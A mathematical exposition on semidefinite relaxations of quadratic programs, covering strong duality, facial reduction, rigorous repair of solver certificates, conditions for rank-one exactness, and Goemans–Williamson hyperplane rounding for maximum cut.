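Strong duality holds when the best certificate equals the relaxation's optimum. Linear programs with a finite optimum always have this property, but semidefinite programs need an extra condition. The usual one is strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, which requires the relaxation to have a feasible matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. Jansson, Chaykin and Keil state the standard theorem in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*. If the relaxation is strictly feasible and its optimum is finite, the primal and dual optima are equal and some $y$ attains the dual optimum. Likewise, if some feasible $y$ makes every eigenvalue of $Z$ positive and the dual optimum is finite, the two optima are equal and some $P$ attains the relaxation's optimum.

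The triangle meets both conditions. The identity matrix is feasible, and when $y = (1,1,1)$, $Z$ has eigenvalues 1, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$. Benedetto Proença, Carli Silva and colleagues (2026) note in *Maximum Cuts and Fractional Cut Covers* that the maximum cut relaxation and its dual are strictly feasible for every graph.

Without strict feasibility, the best bound may exist only as a limit. Maximise $2x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$. The only feasible point is $x = 0$, so the maximum is 0. With $y_0$ for the constant and $y_1$ for the constraint,

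$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} y_0 & -1 \\ -1 & y_1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 \quad\text{requires}\quad y_0 y_1 \ge 1,$$

and the bound is $y_0$. Every positive bound has a certificate, but 0 has none, and a bound of $10^{-6}$ needs $y_1 \ge 10^6$. *Strong duality in conic linear programming* (2013) contains a $3\times3$ example with the same behaviour. The lost $10^{-6}$ rarely matters, but multipliers of this size magnify rounding errors.

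A permanent gap is worse. Pataki (2018), in *On Positive Duality Gaps in Semidefinite Programming*, gives a small example, which becomes the following quadratic program when restated as a maximisation over a matrix and written in terms of $x$:

$$\text{maximise } -x_1^2 - x_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } x_1^2 = 0, \quad x_2^2 + 2x_1x_3 = 1.$$

Since $x_1 = 0$, the second constraint makes $x_2^2 = 1$ and the maximum is $-1$. The relaxation is exact here, because $P_{11} = 0$ forces $P_{13} = 0$ in a positive semidefinite matrix. But the dual condition is

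$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + y_1 & 0 & y_2 \\ 0 & 1 + y_2 & 0 \\ y_2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The zero in the corner forces $y_2 = 0$, so the bound is $0 \cdot y_1 + 1 \cdot y_2 = 0$. If this were a margin, the network would be robust and the relaxation's optimum would be negative, but no multipliers could prove it. This happens because the optimum jumps when the first constraint is relaxed slightly. With $x_1^2 = \epsilon$, the point $x_1 = \sqrt\epsilon$, $x_2 = 0$, $x_3 = 1/(2\sqrt\epsilon)$ has value $-\epsilon$, almost 0. The matrix $Z$ does not depend on the right-hand sides, so any certificate for the original problem also works for the relaxed one, and its bound changes only by $\epsilon y_1$. Letting $\epsilon$ shrink shows that the original bound cannot be below 0. On Pataki's version of the problem, the commercial solver Mosek reported that the multiplier side was infeasible,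 although setting all the multipliers to zero satisfies it.

Facial reduction repairs such problems. Here $P_{11} = 0$ makes the first row and column of $P$ zero, so one can delete them. The remaining $2\times2$ problem has a certificate for $-1$. Some problems need several rounds of reduction, though linear programs never need more than one. The smallest number of rounds needed is the singularity degree, and *On the Singularity Degree of Shor Relaxations for 0-1 Programs* describes it as zero exactly when strict feasibility holds.

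Strict feasibility also matters to the solver. *Complete Facial Reduction in One Step for Spectrahedra* (2017) points out that without it the central path, the curve that interior-point methods follow to the optimum, is undefined. Relaxations of deep networks can also lose strict feasibility. *Affine Facial Reduction for Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary and Mixed-Binary Optimization Problems* (2024) cautions that even strict feasibility does not guarantee numerical stability. These failures can make good certificates hard to find or nonexistent, but they cannot make a valid certificate wrong, because weak duality does not require strict feasibility.

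### Repairing nearly feasible multipliers

Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, so the multipliers they return usually miss the dual constraints by a little. Negative multipliers on inequalities are easy to fix: set them to zero before computing $Z$. A slightly negative eigenvalue of $Z$ needs one more fact, a bound on the size of the feasible matrices. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of $Z$ is $-\delta$ and every feasible $P$ has trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) at most $R$. Then $Z + \delta I \succeq 0$, so $\langle Z, P\rangle \ge -\delta \operatorname{tr} P \ge -\delta R$, and

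$$\langle A_0, P\rangle \;\le\; b^\top y - \langle Z, P\rangle \;\le\; b^\top y + \delta R.$$

Adding $\delta R$ therefore restores a valid bound.

For example, suppose a solver returns $y = (0.75, 0.74, 0.75)$ for the triangle. The sum is 2.24, which is below the relaxation's optimum of 2.25, so it is not a valid bound. The smallest eigenvalue of $Z$ is about $-0.0067$. Every feasible matrix has three ones on its diagonal, so $R = 3$, and the repaired bound is $2.24 + 3 \times 0.0067 = 2.2601$. This bound is valid and only about 0.01 above the relaxation's optimum.

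In a neural network, the trace bound comes from bounds on the activations, the values the neurons compute. Dathathri and colleagues rescale every activation to lie between $-1$ and $1$, so no diagonal entry of $P$ exceeds 1 and the trace is at most the number of activations plus one. They build the repair into the objective, so any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound. With 1,000 activations and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the repair adds about 0.001 to the bound. A margin bound of $-0.05$ stays negative, but one of $-0.0005$ becomes positive and no longer certifies the network.

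Benedetto Proença and colleagues use the same idea for maximum cut and describe it as moving numerical error into the objective value. They raise all the multipliers by $\delta + 10^{-8}$, then compute and store a factor $B$ with $Z \approx B^\top B$. The largest difference they observed between the two sides of this approximation was about $10^{-16}$ times the bound. They note that their experiments do not produce formal proofs, because they measured this difference in floating-point arithmetic rather than with exact fractions.

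Jansson and colleagues prove a similar result using an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of $P$ in place of the trace. If no such bound is known, $Z$ must be positive semidefinite without repair, and their algorithm solves the problem again with a slightly stricter dual constraint until it is. The repair does not require strict feasibility. Jansson (2005) obtains verified error bounds for problems that are not strictly feasible by assuming a boundedness condition instead, in *Termination and Verification for Ill-Posed Semidefinite Programming Problems*.

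### Rounding error

Solvers sometimes return wrong answers without warning. Jansson and colleagues ran the solver SDPT3 on six versions of a $3\times3$ problem, and in five of them the reported primal and dual optimal values violated weak duality. One version had no feasible matrix, yet SDPT3 terminated normally and reported optimal values of 28.2 and 142.9.

Kočvara (2026), in *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies*, found similar trouble with Mosek and another solver, CSDP, on large relaxations of small polynomial problems. These problems are minimisations, so the bounds should lie below the true minimum, which was 0. Most of the errors made the bounds too loose. In one case the correct value was $-0.0101$ and CSDP returned about $-0.0150$. But one CSDP value was $+1.8 \times 10^{-7}$, which is above the true minimum and so not a valid bound. The relaxations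 came from high levels of the hierarchy and are numerically much harder than Shor's, so the results don't indicate how often a solver fails on ordinary problems.

The proof depends only on the numbers in $y$, so the solver that found them doesn't have to be reliable. The check, including the computation of $\delta$, must still be free of error. Interval arithmetic ensures this by replacing each number with an interval certain to contain it, and rounding the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation. The check computes an interval matrix containing $Z$, a guaranteed lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue, and then the upper end of $b^\top y + \delta R$. The data can also be intervals, so one computation can cover a whole family of problems.

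Jansson and colleagues tested this approach on 85 problems from SDPLIB, a standard collection. They minimise, so their rigorous lower bound corresponds to the upper bound here. They obtained it for all 85 problems, and the median extra time was 4.5% of SDPT3's solving time, though on one control problem the check took 636 seconds after a 239-second solve. The opposite bound, which requires proof that a feasible matrix exists, took a median of 2.4 times the solving time. It was infinite for 32 problems that an arbitrarily small change in the data can make infeasible, and SDPT3 had given no warning on 27 of them. Certifying a network requires only the first bound. On large problems, however, the verified bound may be far too loose or infinite, according to *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming* (2016).

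Exact arithmetic goes further by producing a certificate made of fractions, which a simple program can check without rounding. However, $Z$ normally has zero eigenvalues at the optimum, so even a tiny rounding of $y$ can make one negative, as with 0.74 in place of 0.75. *Improving the lower bound on the Laughlin gap* (2026), on a problem in quantum physics, deals with this by leaving small margins in the constraints, some as small as $10^{-10}$, before the exact check. Two independently written programs then verified each certificate. *A New Upper Bound for the Turán Density of the Tetrahedron* (2026) instead rounds the vectors whose outer products make up the matrix, which keeps it positive semidefinite. The bound must then be recomputed with the rounded vectors, and in that case it rose by about $8.7 \times 10^{-8}$.

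## When does the relaxation have a rank-one solution?

A dual certificate gives an upper bound on the true maximum, but it doesn't show that any feasible point comes near that bound. Whether the relaxation gives the true maximum depends on its optimal matrices. Three one-variable problems illustrate this. In each, $P$ has rows $(1, x)$ and $(x, X)$, so $P \succeq 0$ means $X \ge x^2$.

| Problem | True maximum | Relaxation's optimum | Optimal matrices |
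|---|---|---|---|
| maximise $x^2 + x$ subject to $x^2 \le 1$ | $2$, at $x = 1$ | $2$ | only $x = 1$, $X = 1$ (rank one) |
| maximise $x^2$ subject to $x^2 \le 1$ | $1$, at $x = \pm 1$ | $1$ | $X = 1$ with any $x$ from $-1$ to $1$ (rank two, except at the ends) |
| maximise $x$ subject to $x^2 = 1$ and $x \le \tfrac12$ | $-1$, at $x = -1$ | $\tfrac12$ | only $x = \tfrac12$, $X = 1$ (rank two) |

In the last problem, $x = 1$ violates $x \le \tfrac12$, so $x = -1$ is the only feasible point. The relaxation requires only that the average of $x$ be at most $\tfrac12$, and putting weight $\tfrac34$ on $1$ and $\tfrac14$ on $-1$ gives an average of $\tfrac12$.

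Researchers use the word "exact" for three different claims: that the two optimal values agree, that some optimal matrix has rank one, and that the only optimal matrix has rank one. All three hold for $x^2 + x$. For $x^2$, the values agree and rank-one solutions exist, but so do solutions of higher rank. For the last problem, all three claims fail. *Separable QCQPs and Their Exact SDP Relaxations* (Kojima, Kim and Arima, 2026) calls a relaxation exact when the values agree. *Extending Exact SDP Relaxations of Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs* (2025) and *Local-to-Global Exactness of SDP Relaxations for Sparse QCQPs* (2026), both by the same authors, require a rank-one optimal matrix. A bound needs only the values to agree, so that is the default meaning of "exact".

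If some feasible $x$ attains the true maximum, agreement of the values is equivalent to the existence of a rank-one solution. When the values agree, the outer product of $(1, x)$ with itself is feasible and reaches the relaxation's optimum. Conversely, a rank-one optimal matrix contains a feasible point whose value equals the bound. The equivalence can fail if no point attains the maximum. Take

$$\text{maximise } -x_1 \quad \text{subject to } x_1 \ge 0, \quad x_1x_2 \ge 1.$$

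The original problem's feasible values get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it. The relaxation reaches 0 at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ and $X_{11} = X_{12} = X_{22} = 1$, which gives a matrix of rank two. The two problems have the same optimal value, but no optimal matrix has rank one. This cannot happen for the margin of a network over a closed box, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its maximum.

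### What a solver returns

The average of two optimal matrices is also optimal. Its rank is at least as high as either one's, because the average of two positive semidefinite matrices sends a vector to zero only if both matrices do. So when there are several optimal matrices, most have the highest rank in the optimal set, and any rank-one solutions lie on its boundary.

Interior-point solvers stay away from that edge. They add a term $\mu \log\det P$ to the objective, which falls to minus infinity as any eigenvalue of $P$ approaches zero, and then let $\mu$ shrink towards zero. For the problem of maximising $x^2$, the solver maximises

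$$X + \mu\log(X - x^2) + \mu\log(1 - X).$$

The best $x$ is 0 for any $X$ and $\mu$. The solver therefore converges to the identity matrix, which has rank two. Its first column gives $x = 0$, the worst feasible point of the original problem.

The same thing happens in general if the relaxation and its dual are both strictly feasible. Write the constraints as equations, and let $P_\mu$ be the solver's target for a given $\mu$. The matching dual matrix is $Z_\mu = \mu P_\mu^{-1}$. For any optimal matrix $P^\star$, the equations and weak duality give $\langle P^\star, Z_\mu\rangle \le N\mu$, where $N$ is the number of rows, and hence

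$$\langle P^\star, P_\mu^{-1}\rangle \le N.$$

If $P_\mu$ shrank to zero in a direction where $P^\star$ is positive, its inverse would grow without bound in that direction and violate this inequality. The limit is therefore positive in every direction where any optimal matrix is positive, so no optimal matrix has higher rank.

When an interior-point solver returns a rank-one matrix, this is strong evidence that no other optimal matrix exists, but when it returns a rank-two matrix, a rank-one solution may still exist.

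The computed matrix never has exactly rank one, since the solver keeps all its eigenvalues positive. Rank is therefore usually measured by counting the eigenvalues above some tolerance, perhaps $10^{-6}$ times the largest. No tolerance is right for every problem, and the count depends on the units. Suppose we maximise $y^2$ subject to $y^2 \le 10^{-8}$, which is the $x^2$ problem in other units. The solver returns a diagonal matrix with entries $1$ and $10^{-8}$. This matrix passes as rank one, although its slack equals the largest feasible value of $y^2$. A better test is to read $x$ from the first column, check it against the original constraints and compare $f_0(x)$ with the bound. If $x$ is feasible and $f_0(x)$ differs from the bound by $\delta$, then $x$ is within $\delta$ of optimal, whatever the rank.

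Adding the constraint $\operatorname{rank} P = 1$ to the relaxation would exclude higher-rank solutions, but it would restore the original NP-hard problem. For maximum cut, the rank-one matrices with ones on the diagonal correspond one-to-one to the $2^{n-1}$ ways to divide $n$ nodes into two groups. The useful theorems identify problems whose relaxation has a rank-one solution even without this constraint.

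### One quadratic constraint

With a single quadratic constraint, the relaxation has a rank-one solution whenever it has an optimal solution at all. The objective and the constraint may both be nonconvex. The proof rests on a lemma of Sturm and Zhang about splitting a matrix, which Kojima and colleagues also use. If $P \succeq 0$ has rank $r$ and $\langle B, P\rangle \le 0$, then

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^r v_iv_i^\top \quad\text{with}\quad v_i^\top B v_i \le 0 \text{ for every } i,$$

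and if $\langle B, P\rangle = 0$, the vectors can be chosen so that every $v_i^\top B v_i$ is zero.

To prove it, start with any splitting of $P$ into $r$ outer products. If $p^\top Bp > 0$ for one vector and $s^\top Bs < 0$ for another, replace them by

$$\frac{p + ts}{\sqrt{1+t^2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s - tp}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}.$$

The sum of the two outer products is the same for every $t$. As $t$ grows from zero, the value of $B$ at the first new vector goes from positive to negative, so it is zero for some $t$. We set that vector aside and repeat with the others. Eventually the remaining values all have the same sign, and since their sum is at most zero, none is positive.

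Let $P$ be optimal for a problem with the single constraint $\langle M_1, P\rangle \le 0$. Split $P$ in this way with $B = M_1$, and let $t_i$ be the first entry of $v_i$.

1. If $t_i \ne 0$, then $v_i/t_i = (1, x_i)$ for some point $x_i$, and $x_i$ is feasible because $v_i^\top M_1v_i \le 0$.
2. If $t_i = 0$, then one can add more of $v_iv_i^\top$ to $P$ or remove it without breaking a constraint. Since $P$ is optimal, this term contributes nothing to the objective, so drop it.
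3. The corner entry gives $\sum_i t_i^2 = 1$, so what remains is a weighted average of the matrices of feasible points. At least one of these points has a value as high as the average, and its matrix is a rank-one solution.

The S-lemma is the dual version of this result. Suppose some point satisfies $f_1(x) < 0$. Then $f_0(x) \le \gamma$ holds at every $x$ with $f_1(x) \le 0$ if and only if some multiplier $y \ge 0$ makes $\gamma - f_0(x) + y f_1(x)$ nonnegative for all $x$. This nonnegativity is equivalent to one matrix being positive semidefinite. Every true bound therefore has a certificate, including the best one. The result can fail without such a point. In the earlier example of maximising $2x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$, no point satisfies the strict inequality, and the best bound has no certificate.

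The best-known application is the trust-region problem of maximising a quadratic function over a ball. Optimisation algorithms solve it when their quadratic model of a function is considered reliable only within a certain distance. The ball keeps the relaxation's feasible set bounded, so an optimal matrix always exists and the relaxation is exact for every quadratic objective. The first two problems in the table are trust-region problems in one dimension.

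### Adding constraints without losing exactness

*Extending Exact SDP Relaxations* uses the splitting lemma to add constraints to a problem that already has a rank-one solution. The authors' condition is that if a positive semidefinite matrix makes one of the new constraints tight, $\langle A, P\rangle = 0$, then it must satisfy all the other constraints, old and new. If the enlarged relaxation has an optimal matrix $P$, it then has one of rank one:

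1. If $P$ makes a new constraint tight, split $P$ into vectors that each make it tight. By the condition, each vector satisfies every constraint, and the argument for a single constraint applies.
2. If $P$ makes no new constraint tight, then $P$ also solves the old relaxation, which has a rank-one solution $\hat P$. If $\hat P$ satisfies the new constraints, it is the solution we want.
3. If it doesn't, move in a straight line from $P$ towards $\hat P$. Every matrix on the way is optimal for the old relaxation. The last one that satisfies the new constraints makes one of them tight, which brings us back to the first case.

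Checking the condition requires solving one semidefinite program for each pair of constraints. Suppose a problem's relaxation has a rank-one solution and a bounded feasible set, and the problem's own feasible set has a nonempty interior. Removing a small ball from that interior then preserves the rank-one solution, even though the hole makes the feasible set nonconvex.

The starting problem can also have no constraints. Kojima, Arima and Kim (2025), in *Constructing QCQP Instances Equivalent to Their SDP Relaxations*, treat each constraint as excluding a region. If no excluded region, boundary included, contains an interior point of another, the relaxation is exact for every quadratic objective that gives it a finite optimum. They illustrate this with an ellipse with seven elliptical holes. In the last problem of the table, the excluded region $x > \tfrac12$ overlaps both $x^2 > 1$ and $x^2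 < 1$, so the theorem does not apply.

Kojima and colleagues warn that the requirement of a finite optimum matters. In the earlier interval example, the linear constraints $x \ge -1$ and $x \le 2$ exclude regions that do not overlap, yet the relaxation for maximising $x^2$ is unbounded.

These theorems hold for any objective because they constrain the rank of every corner of the relaxation's feasible set. A corner, or extreme point, is a matrix that is not the midpoint of two other feasible matrices. *Extreme Points of Spectrahedra* (2024) proves that every rank-one feasible matrix is a corner, provided the right-hand sides of the equations are not all zero. A linear objective reaches its maximum over a closed and bounded feasible set at some corner, so if every corner has rank one, the relaxation is exact for every objective. For $x^2 = 1$ and $x \le \tfrac12$, the feasible matrices form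 a segment with a rank-one corner at $x = -1$ and a rank-two corner at $x = \tfrac12$. The relaxation is exact for maximising $-x$ over these constraints because the maximum is at the rank-one corner.

### Counting constraints

The Barvinok–Pataki bound limits the rank of corners by counting constraints. If a semidefinite program has $m$ equations and an optimal solution, then it has an optimal matrix whose rank $r$ satisfies

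$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le m.$$

The condition $P_{00} = 1$ counts as one of the equations. An inequality counts only if it is tight at that solution.

The proof also gives an algorithm for reducing the rank. We write an optimal $P$ of rank $r$ as $VV^\top$, where $V$ has $r$ columns, and consider the matrices $V(I + t\Delta)V^\top$ for a symmetric $r \times r$ matrix $\Delta$. This $\Delta$ has $r(r+1)/2$ free entries. If that is more than $m$, some nonzero $\Delta$ keeps all $m$ equations satisfied for every $t$. The objective cannot change either, since otherwise either increasing or decreasing $t$ from zero would improve it. We then increase or decrease $t$ until $I + t\Delta$ acquires a zero eigenvalue. The resulting matrix is still optimal, and its rank is lower by at least one. We repeat these steps until the current rank $r$ satisfies $r(r+1)/2 \le m$.

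For the $x^2$ problem, the interior-point solver returned the identity matrix. There, $\Delta$ has three free entries but only two tight constraints, $P_{00} = 1$ and $X = 1$. Changing only the off-diagonal entry preserves both constraints and gives the matrix with rows $(1, t)$ and $(t, 1)$, which drops to rank one at the two true solutions, $t = \pm 1$.

The count also gives the right rank in the other examples. For $x^2 + x$ the count is again two, so the rank can be one. For $x^2 = 1$ with $x \le \tfrac12$ it is three, which allows rank two, and the only optimal matrix has rank two. The maximum cut relaxation of the triangle also has three equations, and the vectors at 120 degrees give rank two. *Implicit Redundancy and Degeneracy in Conic Program* (2024) tightens the bound for some programs that are not strictly feasible by subtracting a measure of hidden redundancy from $m$.

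The bound guarantees rank one only if $m \le 2$. If the problem has linear terms, fixing the corner entry counts as one of these constraints, so only one quadratic constraint is allowed, as before. A problem without linear terms doesn't need that entry, so it can have two quadratic constraints. When $m$ is larger, the bound is above one but often far below the size of the matrix. For example, with 100 variables equal to $\pm1$ and no linear terms, some optimal matrix has rank at most 13.

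*Separable QCQPs* extends the count to problems without linear terms whose variables fall into separate blocks, each with its own matrix. A block of rank $r$ adds $r(r+1)/2$ to the left-hand side, and each inequality that is not tight adds 1. If an optimal solution exists, and every optimal solution has a total of at least $m - 1$ nonzero block matrices and constraint slacks, then some optimal solution has blocks all of rank at most one. This is because a block of rank two or more would add at least 3 and the other nonzero blocks and slacks at least $m - 2$, giving a total of at least $m + 1$, which exceeds the bound.

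An example by Kojima and colleagues shows how suddenly exactness can disappear. Restated as a maximisation, with one variable fixed at 1, it is

$$\text{maximise } w^2 - u^2 \quad \text{subject to } (u - \alpha)(u - 4) \le 0, \quad w^2 \le (u-2)(u-3).$$

The second constraint excludes every $u$ strictly between 2 and 3. At $\alpha = 2$, the point $u = 2$ is optimal, and both the true maximum and the relaxation's optimum are $-4$. At $\alpha = 2.01$, $u = 2$ is infeasible and the best choice is $u = 3$, so the true maximum drops to $-9$. The relaxation's optimum drops only to about $-4.10$, because the relaxation still allows averages between 2 and 3. The relaxation's optimal matrix now has rank two.

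### Signs and sparse problems

Some problems with any number of constraints have rank-one solutions because of the signs of their coefficients. Suppose the off-diagonal entries of $M_0$ are all nonnegative, and those of every constraint matrix $M_i$ are all zero or negative. Take any feasible $P$ and set $v_j = \sqrt{P_{jj}}$, so that $v_0 = 1$. Since $P$ is positive semidefinite,

$$P_{jk} \le \sqrt{P_{jj}P_{kk}} = v_jv_k.$$

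Replacing $P$ by $vv^\top$ therefore keeps the diagonal and lowers none of the other entries, so the objective does not decrease and no constraint function $\langle M_i, P\rangle$ increases. The new matrix has rank one and remains feasible.

More problems meet this condition after a change of variables from $x_j$ to $-x_j$, which reverses the signs of the off-diagonal entries in one row and column of every matrix. The problem can be represented by a graph with a node for each variable and one for the constant, where an edge joins two nodes if any of the matrices has a nonzero entry for that pair. An edge is favourable if its entries have the signs required above, unfavourable if all of them have the opposite signs, and mixed otherwise. Sojoudi and Lavaei proved in 2014 that the relaxation is exact if there are no mixed edges and every cycle contains an even number of unfavourable ones. Under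 these conditions, reversing the signs of suitable variables makes every edge favourable. If the graph is a forest, meaning that it has no cycles, the relaxation is exact as long as no edge is mixed.

In maximum cut, every edge of the graph is unfavourable. A triangle has three edges, an odd number, so the theorem does not apply, and the relaxation has a gap. Removing one edge leaves a forest, which explains why the bound was then exactly 2. The theorem shows that the relaxation is exact for a cycle of four nodes. It does not cover a cycle of five nodes, for which the relaxation gives about 4.52 although the best cut crosses 4 edges. In the last problem of the table, $x$ has a positive coefficient in both the objective and the constraint $x \le \tfrac12$, so the single edge between $x$ and the constant is mixed.

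Real problems rarely fit one pattern, but patterns can sometimes be combined. Suppose the variables fall into blocks that share constraints, but variables from different blocks are never multiplied together. *Separable QCQPs* shows that the whole relaxation is exact if it has an optimal solution and each block's relaxation is exact for every right-hand side that gives it a finite optimum. In an optimal solution, each block contributes some amount to each constraint. Each block's matrix must be optimal for the smaller problem with those contributions as its limits, since otherwise a better matrix for that block would improve the whole solution. The smaller relaxations are exact, so the whole relaxation is too. Convex blocks and blocks with the right signs always meet the condition on blocks, because their exactness doesn't depend on the constants in the constraints.

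*Local-to-Global Exactness* deals with blocks that overlap. It adds edges to the graph until every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge joining two nodes that are not consecutive in the cycle. It then takes the maximal cliques, which are groups of mutually joined nodes that can't be extended. If each clique's part of the matrix has rank at most one, some choice of the missing entries gives the whole matrix rank at most one too. It is therefore enough to find a solution of rank at most one to each clique's local problem, with its limits and the shared entries fixed by an optimal solution of the full relaxation. The condition is easiest to apply when any two cliques share at most one variable. Two local solutions then agree on the square of that variable, and reversing all the signs in one of them, if needed, makes them agree on the variable itself. With two shared variables, the local solutions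 could conflict on the sign of their product, which Kojima and colleagues describe as hard to rule out from the local problems alone.

### Conditions on the multipliers

A certificate can also show that a particular point is optimal. Kim and Kojima (2023), in *Equivalent Sufficient Conditions for Global Optimality of Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Program*, consider a feasible point $x$ and multipliers that have the correct signs and are zero on every constraint that isn't tight at $x$. If the Lagrangian is concave and its gradient is zero at $x$, then its bound equals $f_0(x)$, so $x$ is a global optimum. Kim and Kojima minimise, so their Lagrangian is convex instead.

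The relaxation has only one solution, and it has rank one, if the curvature is strict. Let $P$ and $Z$ be optimal for the relaxation and its dual, with equal values. Then $\langle Z, P\rangle = 0$, and since both matrices are positive semidefinite, $ZP = 0$. The ranks of $Z$ and $P$ therefore add up to at most $n + 1$. Let $Z_1$ be $Z$ without the row and column for the constant. If the curvature is strict, meaning that all the eigenvalues of $Z_1$ are positive, then $Z$ has rank at least $n$, so every optimal $P$ has rank one.

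This condition is simplest for diagonal QCQPs, whose functions contain squares and linear terms but no products of different variables. Then $Z_1$ is diagonal. Let $d_j(y)$ be its entry for $x_j$, and let $z_j(y)$ be the entry of $Z$ that links $x_j$ to the constant. Both are affine functions of the multipliers $y$. Since $Z \succeq 0$, $d_j(y)$ can be zero only if $z_j(y)$ is zero. If no allowed multipliers make both zero for any $j$, the rank-one solution is unique.

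For $x^2 + x$ these quantities are $y - 1$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the second is never zero. For $x^2$ they are $y - 1$ and $0$, which are both zero at $y = 1$. Adding any linear term $cx$ with $c \ne 0$ prevents this, so a random $c$ from a continuous distribution gives a unique rank-one solution with probability one. The last problem has two multipliers, and the quantities are $y_1$ and $\tfrac12(y_2 - 1)$. Both are zero at $y_1 = 0$, $y_2 = 1$, and a small change in the objective only moves the point where this happens. More constraints mean more multipliers, which give the quantities more ways to be zero together even after random changes to the objective.

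Burer and Ye developed conditions for diagonal problems and a class of random ones in *Exact Semidefinite Formulations for a Class of (Random and Non-Random) Nonconvex Quadratic Programs* (2018). Wang and Kılınç-Karzan continued this work for general QCQPs in *On the tightness of SDP relaxations of QCQPs* (2019). Their conditions concern the set of multipliers that give the Lagrangian the right curvature. The original theory assumes that finitely many linear inequalities describe this set. Diagonal problems always satisfy this assumption because each condition $d_j(y) \ge 0$ is linear in $y$. *Exactness in SDP relaxations of QCQPs* (2021) calls the assumption restrictive because it excludes some problems whose relaxations are known to be exact, and reports a later version of the theory for general sets of multipliers.

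Wang and Kılınç-Karzan also distinguish equality of the optimal values from a stronger property. This property concerns the set of pairs (x, t) where x is feasible and t is no better than the objective value at x. It holds when the relaxation describes exactly the convex hull of this set, the smallest convex set containing it. This requires stronger assumptions, but it makes the relaxation useful as part of larger problems, where other terms and constraints may move the optimum.

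### Rank conditions on moment matrices

A solution of higher rank can also guarantee exactness if the matrix contains more information. The moment/sums-of-squares hierarchy, whose first level is Shor's relaxation, uses a matrix at level $k$ whose entries stand for the averages of all products of up to $2k$ variables. Lasserre (2025), in *Rank conditions for exactness of semidefinite relaxations in polynomial optimization*, proves that for a QCQP and $k \ge 2$, level $k$ is exact if its optimal matrix has rank at most $k$. The known rank-one result is a special case. Under this condition, the entries for products of up to $2k - 1$ variables match the averages of a probability distribution over at most $k$ feasible points. These products include every product in the objective, so the bound cannot exceed the true maximum. One can then recover optimal points from the matrix.

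For the $x^2$ problem, taking $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ with equal probability gives a second-level matrix, with rows and columns for $1$, $x$ and $x^2$, of rank two. By Lasserre's theorem, this rank is enough to prove that the second level is exact. At the first level, the same distribution gives the identity matrix, which also has rank two, but rank two does not prove exactness there. For example, the first-level relaxation of $x^2 = 1$ with $x \le \tfrac12$ has a rank-two solution and a gap of $\tfrac32$.

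## How large can the error be when the rank is higher?

When the solution has higher rank, the relaxation gap can be large or zero. The true maximum lies between the value of any feasible point and the relaxation's optimum, so bounding the gap requires a feasible point whose value is provably close to that optimum. For maximum cut, Goemans and Williamson found a way to produce such a point from a matrix of any rank.

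### Rounding with a random hyperplane

Let $P$ be an optimal matrix of the maximum cut relaxation, with one row per node. The rounding has three steps:

1. Factor $P = VV^\top$. Row $i$ of $V$ is a unit vector $v_i$, because $P_{ii} = 1$.
2. Draw a vector $g$ whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. Every direction of $g$ is equally likely, so the vectors at right angles to $g$ form a random hyperplane through the origin.
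3. Set $x_i = 1$ if $v_i \cdot g \ge 0$ and $x_i = -1$ otherwise.

The result is always a cut. The numbers $v_i \cdot g$ are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance $P$, so the procedure is the random sampling described earlier, except that it keeps only the signs.

Suppose the vectors at the endpoints of an edge form an angle $\theta$. The hyperplane meets the plane of these vectors in a line through the origin, and every direction of the line is equally likely. The line separates the vectors if it passes through the angle between them. The possible directions of a line cover an angle of $\pi$, so the probability of separation is $\theta/\pi$. In the relaxation, the same edge contributes $\tfrac12(1 - \cos\theta)$.

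| Angle | Chance of separation | Contribution to the relaxation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.879 |
| 144° | 0.800 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The lowest ratio at any angle is

$$\alpha = \min_{0 < \theta \le \pi} \frac{2\theta}{\pi(1-\cos\theta)} \approx 0.8786.$$

If no edge has a negative weight, we can add up the edges to get

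$$\alpha \cdot (\text{relaxation's optimum}) \;\le\; \text{expected cut} \;\le\; \text{maximum cut} \;\le\; \text{relaxation's optimum}.$$

The relaxation therefore overestimates the maximum cut by at most about 13.8%, however large the graph. Before this result, the best proven constant was $\tfrac12$, which can be achieved by assigning each node to a group with a coin toss.

In the triangle, the vectors are at 120 degrees, so the expected cut is $3 \cdot \tfrac23 = 2$. This is the maximum, so the rounding finds a best cut every time. The only error is in the bound, and the ratio of the maximum cut to the bound is $2 / \tfrac94 \approx 0.889$. The same is true of the cycle of five nodes, where neighbouring vectors are at 144 degrees. The expected cut is $5 \cdot \tfrac45 = 4$, which is again the maximum, and the ratio is $4/4.52 \approx 0.884$.

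The five-cycle was the worst known case in 1995. Feige and Schechtman later constructed graphs whose maximum cut is arbitrarily close to $\alpha$ times the bound, so no better constant holds for this relaxation. The guarantee improves when the bound is a large share $A$ of the total edge weight. For $A$ above about 0.845, Goemans and Williamson prove a ratio of $\arccos(1-2A)/(\pi A)$, which is about 0.90 at $A = 0.95$ and reaches 1 at $A = 1$.

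The error on typical graphs is smaller than in the worst case. Goemans and Williamson tested four kinds of random graph with 50 to 200 nodes and kept the best of 50 random cuts for each graph. These best cuts averaged between 92% and 97% of the bound, depending on the kind and size of graph. Trying many hyperplanes takes little extra computation because the relaxation needs solving only once. In a signal-detection problem, Luo and colleagues found that increasing the number of draws from 1 to 50 brought large gains, but further draws added little.

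### Other objectives over signs

Suppose we maximise $x^\top C x$ over vectors $x$ with entries $\pm 1$, where $C$ is positive semidefinite. The coefficients of the products $x_ix_j$ can now have either sign, so comparing one edge at a time no longer works. Nesterov (1998) proved that the true maximum is still at least $2/\pi \approx 0.637$ times the relaxation's optimum.

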